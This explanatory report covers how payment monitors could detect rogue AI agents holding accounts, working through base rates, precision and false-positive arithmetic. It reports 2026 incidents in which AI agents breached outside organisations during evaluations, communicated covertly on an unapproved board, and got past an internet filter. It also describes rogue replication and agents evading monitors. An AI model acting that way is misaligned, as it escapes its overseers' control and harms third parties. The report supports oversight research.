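# Base rates and false alarms in detecting rogue AI among commercial AI agents

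## What a rogue-AI alert is, and why most alerts could be false

Under proposals for rogue-AI monitoring, banks, card networks and wallet providers would scan the accounts AI agents spend from and flag any that seem to belong to an AI system gathering funds without anyone's authority. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a task, such as buying a flight, without a person directing each step. Consumers and businesses already use such agents lawfully, so a monitor would have to find a few bad accounts among a very large number of good ones. Most of its alerts could therefore be false even if the detector is accurate.

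### The proposal

Researchers were studying whether AI could support itself financially before most agent payment services existed. The tests in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) concerned "autonomous replication and adaptation", the ability of an AI system to make money (through freelance work or cybercrime, for example), spend it on more computing power, install itself on new machines and change approach when a strategy fails. The sums need not be large. In *Signals in the Noise*, a study of how outsiders might detect AI beyond human control, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) estimate that a very active agent could produce more than five million tokens (fragments of words) a day, at a cost of about $75. They also warn that such a system might break into other people's machines instead of paying for computing power, in which case a payment monitor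 would detect nothing.

In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, Denton (2025) suggests monitoring AI agents through their payments. He works on payments at the Bank of England and wrote for its staff blog, so the views are his own. He argues that an AI system cannot act at meaningful scale without money, and that most payments pass through a small number of firms that can already see and block them, as anti-money-laundering and sanctions law requires. Governments could therefore require agent-controlled wallets to be registered, cap their spending, have unusual agent payments flagged and escalated, and keep the power to cut agents off. He accepts that an agent could hold cryptocurrency outside the banks, but expects that governments could still monitor the points where people exchange it for ordinary money. He does not discuss how many of the flagged payments would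 be harmless.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes a related scheme that would continuously monitor transactions among agents for collusion and concentrations of power. The scheme would automate this monitoring because agents may transact far faster than human overseers can follow, and it would hide the trigger conditions from market participants so that they cannot learn to stay just under them.

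Lawful agents make detection harder because they do many of the things that a monitor would look for. Bollinger and colleagues list cryptocurrency wallet activity "inconsistent with known human patterns" among their possible indicators. That could help distinguish a rogue AI from a person, but it would do little to distinguish one from a lawful shopping agent. The consultancy KPMG lists round-the-clock activity with bursts of tiny payments as a red flag for agent payments, but a lawful agent that buys data by the query would behave the same way. Lawful agents are also becoming more common. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) counted 47 servers that let agents make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

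Banks already face a mild form of the problem. According to TechRadar's *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts*, which relays reporting by Axios, several large US banks struggle to tell customers from agents, and authorised agents from rogue ones. For now, the banks worry mostly about agents that customers have given their passwords to.

### What counts as rogue

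An agent account is a payment account, card credential or wallet that an AI agent can spend from without a person approving each payment. An assistant with a stored card and a monthly allowance has one, but an assistant that fills a basket and waits for its owner to press "buy" does not. The name on the account may not show who controls it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents in commerce, points out that rules on customer identity assume a human account holder. These rules leave it unclear who the customer is when an agent runs the wallet.

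A rogue AI is an AI system that controls accounts or money outside the authority of any accountable person or organisation, whatever its motive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one way this can happen, called "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, obtain computing power and keep running after their original task ends, without authorisation from any principal (a person or organisation on whose behalf they act). The company that first deployed them may believe it has switched them off. Investigators could still trace the copies' actions to that company, but the copies count as rogue here because nobody oversees them.

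The press uses the term more loosely. In Scripps News' *AI agents could make banking easier, but experts warn of new risks*, a security analyst applies "rogue" to any agent that pursues its task in a way its developer or deployer did not anticipate. This definition includes many ordinary malfunctions, so it helps to distinguish rogue AI from three things that can look much like it in payment records.

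A criminal's tool is an AI system that a person uses to commit a crime. The offender is that person, whom the police can look for. Bollinger and colleagues leave such cases out of their study because the threat actor is human. These cases are not rare. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* cites a 370% rise in fraud reports that identified AI as an enabler, a figure from the 2025–26 assessment by the UK's national fraud-reporting agency.

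A hijacked agent has a legitimate owner, but an outsider has made it act against the owner's interests. The RUSI commentary is mainly about this case, in which a fraudster tricks the agent into making a payment, and the owner, the bank and the agent's supplier then argue over the loss.

A faulty agent also has a legitimate owner, but it does something the owner did not allow, with no outsider involved. Denton gives the example of a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm the purchase.

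One of the experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed expected many real incidents to fall between these categories, with a person setting a broad task and the agent pursuing it by methods nobody authorised. An agent that a company deployed properly could also begin to acquire outside resources on its own, and its payments might look the same afterwards.

An agent used as a criminal's tool, a hijacked agent and a faulty agent all count as not rogue. An alert on a hijacked agent is therefore counted as false, even though the bank and the agent's owner would both want to receive it. As a result, the share of alerts that point to rogue AI can understate how useful the alerts are to a bank.

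### Counting alerts in 10,000 accounts

Suppose a payment firm monitors 10,000 agent accounts, and a rogue AI controls 10 of them. The firm runs a detector once on every account. The detector flags 80% of the rogue accounts and 1% of the others. All these numbers are assumed, to keep the counting easy.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue accounts | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Accounts that are not rogue | about 100 | about 9,890 | 9,990 |
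| All accounts | about 108 | about 9,892 | 10,000 |

Each flag is an alert, an automatic signal that a person or a second system must look at. The firm gets about 108 alerts, and 8 are correct.

The base rate is the share of all monitored accounts that are rogue, which in the table is 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Recall is the share of rogue accounts that the detector flags, here 8 of 10. The false-positive rate is the share of non-rogue accounts that the detector flags, here about 100 of 9,990, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are rogue, here 8 of 108, or about 7.4%.

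The false-positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of alerts that are false, because both are calculated from the hundred false alerts. Dividing these by the number of accounts that are not rogue gives the false-positive rate, 1%. Dividing them by the total number of alerts gives the share of alerts that are false, about 93%.

### Bayes' theorem and the "99% accurate" mistake

Bayes' theorem for precision is the same count with letters in place of accounts. Take N accounts with base rate b. There are b × N rogue accounts, and a detector with recall r flags r × b × N of them. The other (1 − b) × N accounts are not rogue, and with a false-positive rate f the detector flags f × (1 − b) × N of those. Precision is the rogue flags divided by all the flags. N appears in every term, so it cancels:

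precision = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

With the numbers above, r × b is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, and f × (1 − b) is 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999. Precision is therefore 0.0008 ÷ 0.01079, or 7.4%, as before. Because N cancels, precision depends on how rare rogue accounts are and not on how many accounts the firm monitors, although the number of false alerts still grows with N.

The odds form of the theorem is more convenient for judging a detector. A flag multiplies the odds that an account is rogue by the likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 80% ÷ 1% = 80. Before the test, those odds are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. After a flag they are 80 to 999, or roughly 1 to 12.5, so the account is still probably not rogue even though the flag is strong evidence.

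The detector in the example is also "99% accurate", because it classifies 8 rogue accounts and about 9,890 others correctly out of 10,000. This figure is the chance that the detector classifies an account correctly. Taking it to mean that 99% of alerts are right is the base-rate fallacy, which is judging a result by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the thing it tests for is. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the chance that a flagged account is rogue, since a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9% on these accounts.

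Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) explained the fallacy to computer-security researchers using the example of a medical test. The test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Among a million people, 100 are sick and 99 of them test positive, but 9,999 healthy people also test positive. A patient with a positive result therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

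The condition need not be very rare for this to bite. Young, in *Lecture 73*, a computer-security lecture at the University of Texas at Austin, lets 1% of network traffic be attacks and gives the detector 90% accuracy on attacks and valid connections alike. About 92% of the alarms are then false. (His lecture also uses "accurate" for a system that catches every attack and "precise" for one that never flags legitimate behaviour, which are stricter senses than the ones here.)

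When true cases are scarce, better recall raises precision only slightly. If the detector in the example caught all 10 rogue accounts instead of 8, precision would rise from 7.4% to about 9%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to nearly 14%. Axelsson also found that a large difference in detection rate barely changed the share of alarms that were true, and that the false alarm rate mattered much more.

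### From alert to case to report

Denton's proposal would borrow the system that banks use against money laundering. US examiners of that system work from *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, guidance on the Bank Secrecy Act from FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators. An alert can start with an employee, a police inquiry or an automated system. Older automated systems apply fixed rules, while adaptive ones compare an account with its own history or with similar accounts. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) explains that a rule-based system flags a transaction because it matches a known risk indicator, while an AI-driven system flags one because it resembles a pattern in the data that may be only partly understood.

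A first reviewer then either clears the alert and records why, or passes it to a senior analyst, according to *AML Alert Investigation Workflow* by Sanction Scanner, a compliance software company. The analyst goes through the transaction history, the client's profile and the other parties to the payments. An alert, or group of alerts, that a bank escalates to this kind of full investigation is called a case. A case can end with the bank closing it as a false positive, watching the customer more closely, ending the relationship or filing a report.

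In the United States that last document is the suspicious activity report, or SAR, which a financial institution files with the Treasury when it suspects a crime. Filing one does not prove that a crime occurred. For transactions above set amounts, a bank must file when it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the transaction may involve illegal activity or is designed to evade the Act. It must also file when such a transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for that customer, and the bank finds no reasonable explanation after examining the facts. This last ground seems most likely to apply to a rogue AI that earned its money by honest freelance work.

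FFIEC tells examiners that existing staffing levels should not be the sole basis for the volume of alerts, so a bank with too many alerts may not make its detector less sensitive just to suit its staff. Reviewers may also stop taking alerts seriously if too many are false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships led him to think that most would have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings were false.

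Whether rogue-AI alerts could be useful therefore depends on two questions. At what false-positive rate do real finds become too rare among the alerts for anyone to work with them? And how does the result compare with banks' alert-to-case ratios, meaning the number of alerts they review for each case they open? The standard example for both questions is 10 million agent accounts, 10 of them rogue, with every account scored once by a detector with 80% recall. Rogue accounts are a thousand times rarer in this example than in the table above. But a bank opens a case when something looks suspicious enough to investigate, and many cases end without a crime being found, so a bank that opens one case for every ten alerts has not shown that one alert in ten was right.

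## Estimating how many agent accounts there are and how many are rogue

The standard example uses 10 million agent accounts and 10 rogue ones, but neither number comes from a count. Ten million is far more than the number of agent wallets researchers could find in 2026. Ten is an assumption, because none of the incidents that AI companies had disclosed by early October 2026 is publicly known to have left an AI holding its own money. The available data still give some idea of how wrong each number might be.

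### Counting machine payments

Most of the usable data concern x402, a protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025 to let software pay for things on the web. When a program asks a server for something, such as a database query, the server replies with a price. The program signs a payment, and a company called a facilitator checks it and records it on a blockchain. Payments are nearly always in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar. No person has to approve them, and anyone can count them afterwards because the blockchain is a public ledger.

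Counts of daily x402 payments disagree widely. Grant (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Traffic on Coinbase's Protocol Has Yet to Accelerate*, cites about 131,000 payments a day for February 2026, worth about $28,000, and says that even the busiest day appeared to consist entirely of testing. BeInCrypto reported that the data company Artemis counted only about 57,000 a day that month, down from 731,000 in December. Finbold's *Agentic payments surge to the highest level in 3 months* (2026) reported that by 10 June Artemis was recording 672,800 a day on Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 traffic.

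Merit Systems' *State of Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports 13.5 million x402 payments in the 30 days to 1 July, or 450,000 a day. It also reports about 17,000 a day for the Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from the payment company Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo. Merit has a stake in this market, but its x402 figure is far below the highest one in circulation, which is 75 million payments in 30 days. That figure appears in Splunk's *The Agent Economy*, a vendor's blog post, and iProUP's *Agentes de IA empiezan a mover millones con criptomonedas* (2026) dates it to July. It is hard to believe, because Merit's all-time total on 1 July was 185.9 million, and Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026) put the total across three blockchains at 198.9 million in September. That leaves room for only about 13 million more payments, unless most of July's payments went through channels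 that Hodge did not cover.

### How much of the traffic is real

Payments are easy to fake. The facilitator usually covers the blockchain's fee, so a company can pay itself millions of times at almost no cost, and some public rankings reward services for high volume. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is. They collected all 136.7 million x402 payments that known facilitators put on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. They traced where the paying wallets got their money, grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or a matching pattern in their addresses, and checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the payer's group.

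About 21% of the payments were fictitious: a wallet paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a linked group of wallets, and only 15% reached anyone outside. Three wallets paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds. The June rise that Finbold reported as a surge began when one wallet started paying another at a very high rate.

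Not all of the 64% is fake. A company that runs wallets for its customers might move money between them for good reasons, and Ling and colleagues do not claim otherwise. But these payments are not evidence that independent agents are buying things. Artemis reached a similar view using its own filter, whose rules it keeps secret. According to Four Pillars, that filter classed 64% of x402 payments from November 2025 to February 2026 as "gamed".

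The newest counts need the same caution. In *x402-Zahlungen*, Adrian (2026) reports that the XRP Ledger, another blockchain, was averaging 525,618 x402 payments a day in early October, but warns that this shows neither how many users there are nor how much money moves. COINTURK's *XRPL'de agentic ödemeler 13 milyon işlemi aştı* (2026) reports that 13.5 million payments had brought 168 sellers a total of about 6,982 XRP (the ledger's own currency) and 12,010 dollar tokens, or less than a cent per payment. The dashboard behind the daily average belongs to t54, a company to which Ling and colleagues traced more than a fifth of all x402 payments on Base. Almost none of the payments in t54's group of wallets on Base went to anyone outside the group.

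Even a real payment may not come from an AI agent, since an ordinary script leaves the same record. Hodge, who works for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs, started with $52.7 million of x402 payments and removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. He then applied two tests for an agent. The loose test accepted any wallet that made small payments of varying size. The strict one also required months of activity, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. About 7.5% of the money passed the loose test and 0.6% passed the strict one. Hodge concedes that these shares may be too low, because an agent that buys the same thing at the same price every time looks like a script.

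### Counting wallets and cards

The denominator of the base rate should be the number of accounts, not payments. Ling and colleagues found 491,587 wallets on the Base blockchain and 227,133 on Solana that had made at least one x402 payment. According to Splunk, Coinbase claims a similar number of buyers, 590,000. Few of these wallets are active at any one time. On Base, 175,234 wallets paid in October 2025 but only 14,581 in January 2026, and 73% of all the wallets paid on only one day.

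Ling and colleagues also trained a model on hand-labelled examples to classify the 457,400 Base wallets that made payments outside any linked group. The model flagged 88% of them as behaving like manufactured traffic, leaving roughly 56,000. Ling and colleagues warn that it may reproduce its labellers' biases about what fake traffic looks like, since real agents also behave automatically and repetitively.

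Other sources also point to tens of thousands of agent accounts. Dune, a blockchain data platform, counted about 21,000 agents in the Base section of ERC-8004, a public register for AI agents. Registration is voluntary, however, and Hodge found that most participants do not use the register. Some wallets look like agent accounts but do not qualify. For example, CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes a tool, launched on Base in May 2026, that lets an agent propose a payment but requires the user to approve it.

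The card networks publish much less. Visa had 5.2 billion card credentials in circulation in October 2026, across every kind of customer, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Visa did not disclose how many of its 281 billion yearly transactions came from agents, and its chief executive called the business "very small", according to Hobart-Williams's *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026). Hobart-Williams also mentions research, cited by Mastercard, that attributes 0.4% of online purchases worldwide to agents, but these are "agent-mediated" purchases, which may well include some that a person confirmed. Mastercard's management described its agent volumes as not yet significant, though rising every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*.

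Much of the card activity has been testing. The research company Forrester lists "hundreds" of agent transactions in Visa's pilots by December 2025. It also lists a payment by Mastercard and the bank Santander in March 2026, which Mastercard said was not a commercial rollout. That same month, OpenAI closed Instant Checkout, which let people buy things inside ChatGPT. In November 2026, Visa was still recruiting merchants and payment companies to test whether they could recognise an agent's transaction.

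China may be the exception. Forrester reports that AI Pay, a service from the payment company Alipay, had processed more than 120 million transactions by February 2026, mostly food and drink ordered through Alibaba's Qwen assistant. That could easily mean millions of users. Alibaba's published rules allow both immediate payment and payment under conditions set in advance, and only the second clearly fits the definition of an agent account. Accounts whose users confirm each order themselves do not count, but if most Qwen users don't do this, the world may already have millions of agent accounts.

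Outside that case, "millions of accounts" describes an expectation, though a reasonable one. Mastercard finds that one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase without them, which would be 10 million people in a country with 100 million cardholders. That figure doesn't show when they will do so. Longer-range forecasts are even less precise. iProUP quotes an investor in the sector who expects up to 100 billion agents making transactions.

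### What the 2026 incidents show

Several AI agents acted outside their authority in 2026, and the clearest cases happened during their developers' own testing or training. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to work out how the evaluation was scored, so money does not appear to have been a motive.

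In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. This gave the model a foothold on other people's machines, but not a payment account. The Press Trust of India reported that in September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. The only known gain in the two OpenAI cases was information.

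None of these agents would count as rogue here. OpenAI and Anthropic were still responsible for them and could shut them down, and no agent is known to have obtained funds or an account. A payment monitor would have had nothing to flag in any of the four cases.

So there are no confirmed rogue accounts, but the true number could be higher. The agents in these cases were running inside projects that their developers could investigate afterwards. An AI that had left its developer's systems, earned money by selling a service and paid its bills would leave no such trail, and it might have no victim to complain. Payment records would not identify it either, since, as Hodge points out, most owners never declare which agents are theirs and nobody verifies the declarations that exist. Random audits would not settle the question, because at rates this low an auditor could check many accounts and find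 nothing.

### Why test results cannot fill the gap

Misbehavior rates from safety tests are a poor guide to how many agent accounts are rogue. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw unsanctioned internet actions in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%) with safeguards switched off. Applying that rate to 10 million agent accounts would give 820,000 rogue ones, which is implausibly high.

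The small sample of 122 runs is a minor problem, though chance alone could put the underlying rate anywhere from about 4.5% to 14%. The larger problem is that the test didn't measure how many accounts are rogue. It counted runs, while a monitor would deal with accounts that may stay open for years. Testers also switch safeguards off to see what a model can do without them, while a company selling a shopping agent leaves them on. And an agent that takes an unsanctioned action on the internet is still many steps from controlling money that nobody oversees. It would have to get away from its operator, obtain funds, find somewhere to keep them and go on running.

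Test rates also vary widely between models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A base rate taken from either figure would depend mainly on which model the testers picked.

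Tests can still show which kinds of behaviour are possible, which is a good reason not to estimate the number of rogue accounts at zero.

### The more common bad accounts

Fraudsters' accounts, hijacked agents and faulty agents almost certainly far outnumber rogue AIs, but there is no good count of them among agent accounts either. RUSI cites a rise in reports of AI-enabled fraud, but a growth rate does not show what share of accounts fraudsters run. Banks that struggle to recognise agents at all cannot measure that share.

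In a large test of how often agents are faulty, Visa gave 22 AI models 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. The model had to find out what a customer needed and buy nothing if nothing suited. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase, so in about 23% of all runs the model bought something it should not have, or bought before it had asked enough questions. Like the Security Institute's figure, this is not a rate from real-world use, because the customers were simulated and Visa chose tasks that were meant to be hard. Also, an agent that buys the wrong television may still be acting within its authority.

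If we assume that fraudsters run one agent account in a thousand, the standard example contains 10,000 fraudulent accounts, a thousand for every rogue one. These accounts count as not rogue, so a detector that picks up on suspicious behaviour in general will flag many of them, which lowers its precision.

Operators who pay themselves to inflate their numbers also belong on the list. They may not be breaking any law, but their wallets are active day and night, are funded from one source and make tiny identical payments. A monitor might look for much the same signs to detect an AI that finances its own copies.

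### Accounts, owners or payments

The base rate also depends on what the monitor counts. The standard example counts accounts, and the table below describes the same ten rogue accounts in four ways. All the inputs are assumed. One AI controls all ten rogue accounts, and each lawful owner has two accounts. A lawful account makes 10 payments a month, and a rogue one makes 1,000. The firm closes each rogue account after three months. An account-month is one account open for one month.

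| Unit | Rogue | All | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | 10 | 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| Actor (whoever controls the accounts) | 1 | about 5 million | 1 in 5 million |
| Payment, over one month | 10,000 | about 100 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Account-month, over one year | 30 | 120 million | 1 in 4 million |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is 500-fold, though nothing about the rogue AI has changed.

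Gaps are just as large in real payment data. Ling and colleagues found that one operator, lnpay, had 337 wallets that made 23% of all x402 payments on Base but were only 0.07% of the paying wallets. It takes 112 wallets to account for more than half of the payments, but only three operators. The proportion also depends on the time period, since a single rogue wallet would have been one in 14,581 of the wallets that paid in January 2026 but one in 491,587 of those that paid over the whole nine months. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, also reports an analysis by the company Chainalysis in which the median wallet made its first payment 18 minutes after its first deposit, compared with 73 days in late 2025. A monitor that scores accounts once a month could miss much of a short-lived wallet's activity.

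The account is the most practical unit for a bank because a bank can freeze or close it. But if a single AI holds ten accounts, finding one may lead investigators to the rest, and a count by account does not credit the detector for that. Whatever the unit, recall, the false-positive rate and the base rate must all use the same one. A 1% false-positive rate produces about 100,000 false alerts when the firm scores 10 million accounts once, but about a million when it scores their 100 million monthly payments.

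### Low, middle and high scenarios

There are no confirmed cases to count, so any figure for the number of rogue accounts is an assumption. It helps to make separate assumptions about how many rogue AIs there are and how many accounts each one holds.

| Scenario | Rogue AIs | Accounts each | Rogue accounts | Base rate among 10 million accounts | Base rate among 500,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
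| Low | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| Middle | 2 | 5 | 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 |
| High | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |

All the entries for rogue AIs and their accounts are assumptions. The 500,000 in the last column is close to the measured number of wallets that have paid over x402 on Base, though many of those wallets probably don't belong to agents. The 10 million is an expected figure for a later market.

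In the low scenario, one agent has escaped from its owner and keeps a single wallet. In the middle scenario, a few systems each spread their money over a handful of accounts in case one is closed. Two measured facts suggest that the high scenario is possible. Lnpay's 337 wallets show that software can run hundreds of accounts cheaply. And if each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face had somehow opened an account and kept it, those agents alone would have come close to 1,000 accounts.

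The standard example uses the middle scenario in the larger market, where one account in a million is rogue. This rate is easy to scale up or down and gives simple counts, since a detector with 80% recall finds eight of the ten rogue accounts. It is not a best estimate. The evidence is equally compatible with no rogue accounts at all, in which case every alert would be false however good the detector was. The evidence also doesn't rule out the high scenario, where rogue accounts would be a hundred times more common.

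Raising the assumed number of agent accounts from 500,000 to 10 million changes the base rate by a factor of 20, while moving from the low scenario to the high one changes it by a factor of 1,000. One well-documented case of an AI running an account that nobody oversees would therefore improve the estimate more than better counts of agent accounts.

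## Calculating how low the false-positive rate must be

In the standard example, the detector flags 8 of the 10 rogue accounts. The number of false alerts is the false-positive rate times the other 9,999,990 accounts, or about 100,000 at a rate of 1%. This means 8 of about 100,008 alerts are correct, a precision of 0.008%.

The table repeats the calculation for five false-positive rates. The rates are assumptions, and the other columns follow from them by arithmetic.

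| False-positive rate | False alerts | Correct alerts | Precision | False alerts per rogue account found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 100,000 | 8 | 0.008% | 12,500 |
| 0.1% | about 10,000 | 8 | 0.08% | 1,250 |
| 0.01% | about 1,000 | 8 | 0.8% | 125 |
| 0.001% | about 100 | 8 | 7.4% | 12.5 |
| 0.0001% | about 10 | 8 | 44% | 1.25 |

The last column gives the false positive index, a term used in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie-detector tests for US government staff. For a payment firm, it is the number of harmless accounts that reviewers must clear for each rogue one they find.

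The detector in the fourth row has 7.4% precision, the same as the detector with a 1% false-positive rate in the earlier example of 10,000 accounts. Rogue accounts are a thousand times rarer here, so the false-positive rate has to be a thousand times lower to give the same precision.

### Solving for the highest tolerable rate

A firm can also decide what precision it needs and work back to the false-positive rate. The starting point is the formula for precision, with the same letters as before and p for precision:

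p = (r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Multiplying both sides by the denominator and moving the terms that contain r × b to one side gives:

p × f × (1 − b) = r × b × (1 − p)

Dividing by p × (1 − b) then leaves f by itself:

f = (r × b × (1 − p)) ÷ (p × (1 − b))

For 50% precision, (1 − p) ÷ p is 1, so the false-positive rate can be at most 0.8 × 0.000001 ÷ 0.999999, or about 0.8 per million. This allows 8 false alerts among the 10 million accounts, one for each rogue account the detector finds. For 4% precision, a benchmark from banks' experience with money-laundering alerts, (1 − p) ÷ p is 24, so the maximum rate is about 19 per million.

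| Precision wanted | Highest tolerable false-positive rate | False alerts this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 per million | 8 |
| 20% | 3.2 per million | 32 |
| 10% | 7.2 per million | 72 |
| 4% | 19 per million | 192 |
| 1% | 79 per million | 792 |

Because 1 − b is almost exactly 1, the tolerable false-positive rate is roughly recall times the base rate times the number of false alerts the firm will accept for each correct one. The table also shows that even a firm content for one alert in a hundred to be right needs a false-positive rate below 0.008%.

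Medical researchers do the same calculation when they plan screening programmes. According to the review article *High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer*, about 40 people in 100,000 develop the disease each year, and a test with 60% to 100% recall needs a false-positive rate of 0.2% to 0.4% to reach 10% precision, or nine false positives for each true case, which the review describes as acceptable. The formula above gives matching rates of 0.22% at 60% recall and 0.36% at 100%. Reaching 10% precision in the standard example requires a false-positive rate about 400 times lower, because rogue accounts are 400 times rarer than new cases of the cancer.

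Few single tests can discriminate this well. *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125 for early detection*, another ovarian cancer paper, uses a target of 20% precision for a disease that affects one woman in 2,500 a year. The disease must therefore be 500 times more common among the women flagged by screening than among all the women tested. A blood test has to achieve a factor of 50, and an ultrasound scan supplies a further factor of 10. If one account in a million is rogue, the same target requires a factor of 200,000.

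Anyone who puts a published error rate into the formula should check what it measures. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) lists computer-security papers that use "false alarm rate" for different quantities. Some mean the false-positive rate, some mean the share of alarms that are false, and some mean the share of attacks the detector misses. For the detector with 7.4% precision, these three figures are 0.001%, 93% and 20%.

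### Why better recall adds little

In the example of 10,000 accounts, finding the last two rogue accounts hardly changes precision, though it matters a good deal to the people looking for them.

| Recall | False-positive rate | Rogue accounts found | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 8 | 100 | 7.4% |
| 100% | 0.001% | 10 | 100 | 9.1% |
| 80% | 0.0001% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
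| 40% | 0.0001% | 4 | 10 | 29% |

Catching all ten rogue accounts instead of eight would raise precision by at most a quarter. Lowering the false-positive rate can help much more, because a tenfold cut multiplies precision nearly tenfold as long as false alerts greatly outnumber correct ones. The gain is smaller once they don't. The detector in the last row misses six of the ten rogue accounts, yet its alerts are almost four times as likely to be right as those in the first row.

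Most detectors give each account a score and flag the accounts above some threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but also reduces recall. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured this trade-off for a monitor that looks for AI agents that quietly fail at their tasks. Lowering the false-positive rate from 10% to 5% reduced recall from 63% to 58%. If 1% of an agent's runs fail, this change would raise precision from 6% to 10%.

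The loss of recall can be much larger. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (Fienberg, 2002), a press statement by the chair of the committee that reviewed lie-detector tests, describes a hypothetical agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If the agency sets the test to catch 8 of the spies, about 1,600 people fail. If it sets the test so that only about 40 innocent people fail, it catches 2 spies. Precision rises from 0.5% to about 5%, but recall falls from 80% to 20%. The committee found neither result acceptable.

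At the stricter setting, the lie detector's false-positive rate is about 0.4%. A detector of the same quality would flag about 40,000 of the 10 million agent accounts and find two of the rogue ones. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more rogue accounts, so it cannot make up for a weak detector.

### If rogue accounts are rarer or more common

There could be far more or far fewer than the assumed ten rogue accounts, so the table below also gives the precision for other numbers. The first results column shows the low scenario described earlier, and the last shows the high scenario. Recall is 80% throughout.

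| False-positive rate | 1 rogue account | 10 rogue accounts | 100 rogue accounts | 1,000 rogue accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0008% | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 0.001% | 0.8% | 7.4% | 44% | 89% |
| 0.0001% | 7.4% | 44% | 89% | 99% |
| Highest rate for 50% precision | 0.08 per million | 0.8 per million | 8 per million | 80 per million |
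| Highest rate for 4% precision | 1.9 per million | 19 per million | 192 per million | 1,920 per million |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because ten times as many rogue accounts have the same effect on precision as a false-positive rate ten times lower. So if the number of rogue accounts is uncertain by a factor of ten, the false-positive rate needed for a given precision is too. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, about one alert in 1,250 is right in the low scenario and nearly one in two in the high scenario, and nobody could tell a buyer in advance which to expect.

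The figures in the first column are averages. With a single rogue account, there is an 80% chance that the detector flags it and a 20% chance that every alert is false.

Precision depends on how common the target is, so a precision figure from a test does not carry over to a setting where the target is rarer. With the false-positive rate set at 10%, Naagarajan and Streif found that about 98% of their monitor's flags were right, but 87% of the runs in their test data had failed. With the same error rates, if one run in a million failed, about six flags in a million would be right. In the National Research Council's example of a lie detector with fixed accuracy, 81% of the people who fail the test are guilty when half of those tested are guilty, but the figure falls to 0.4% when one in 1,000 is guilty.

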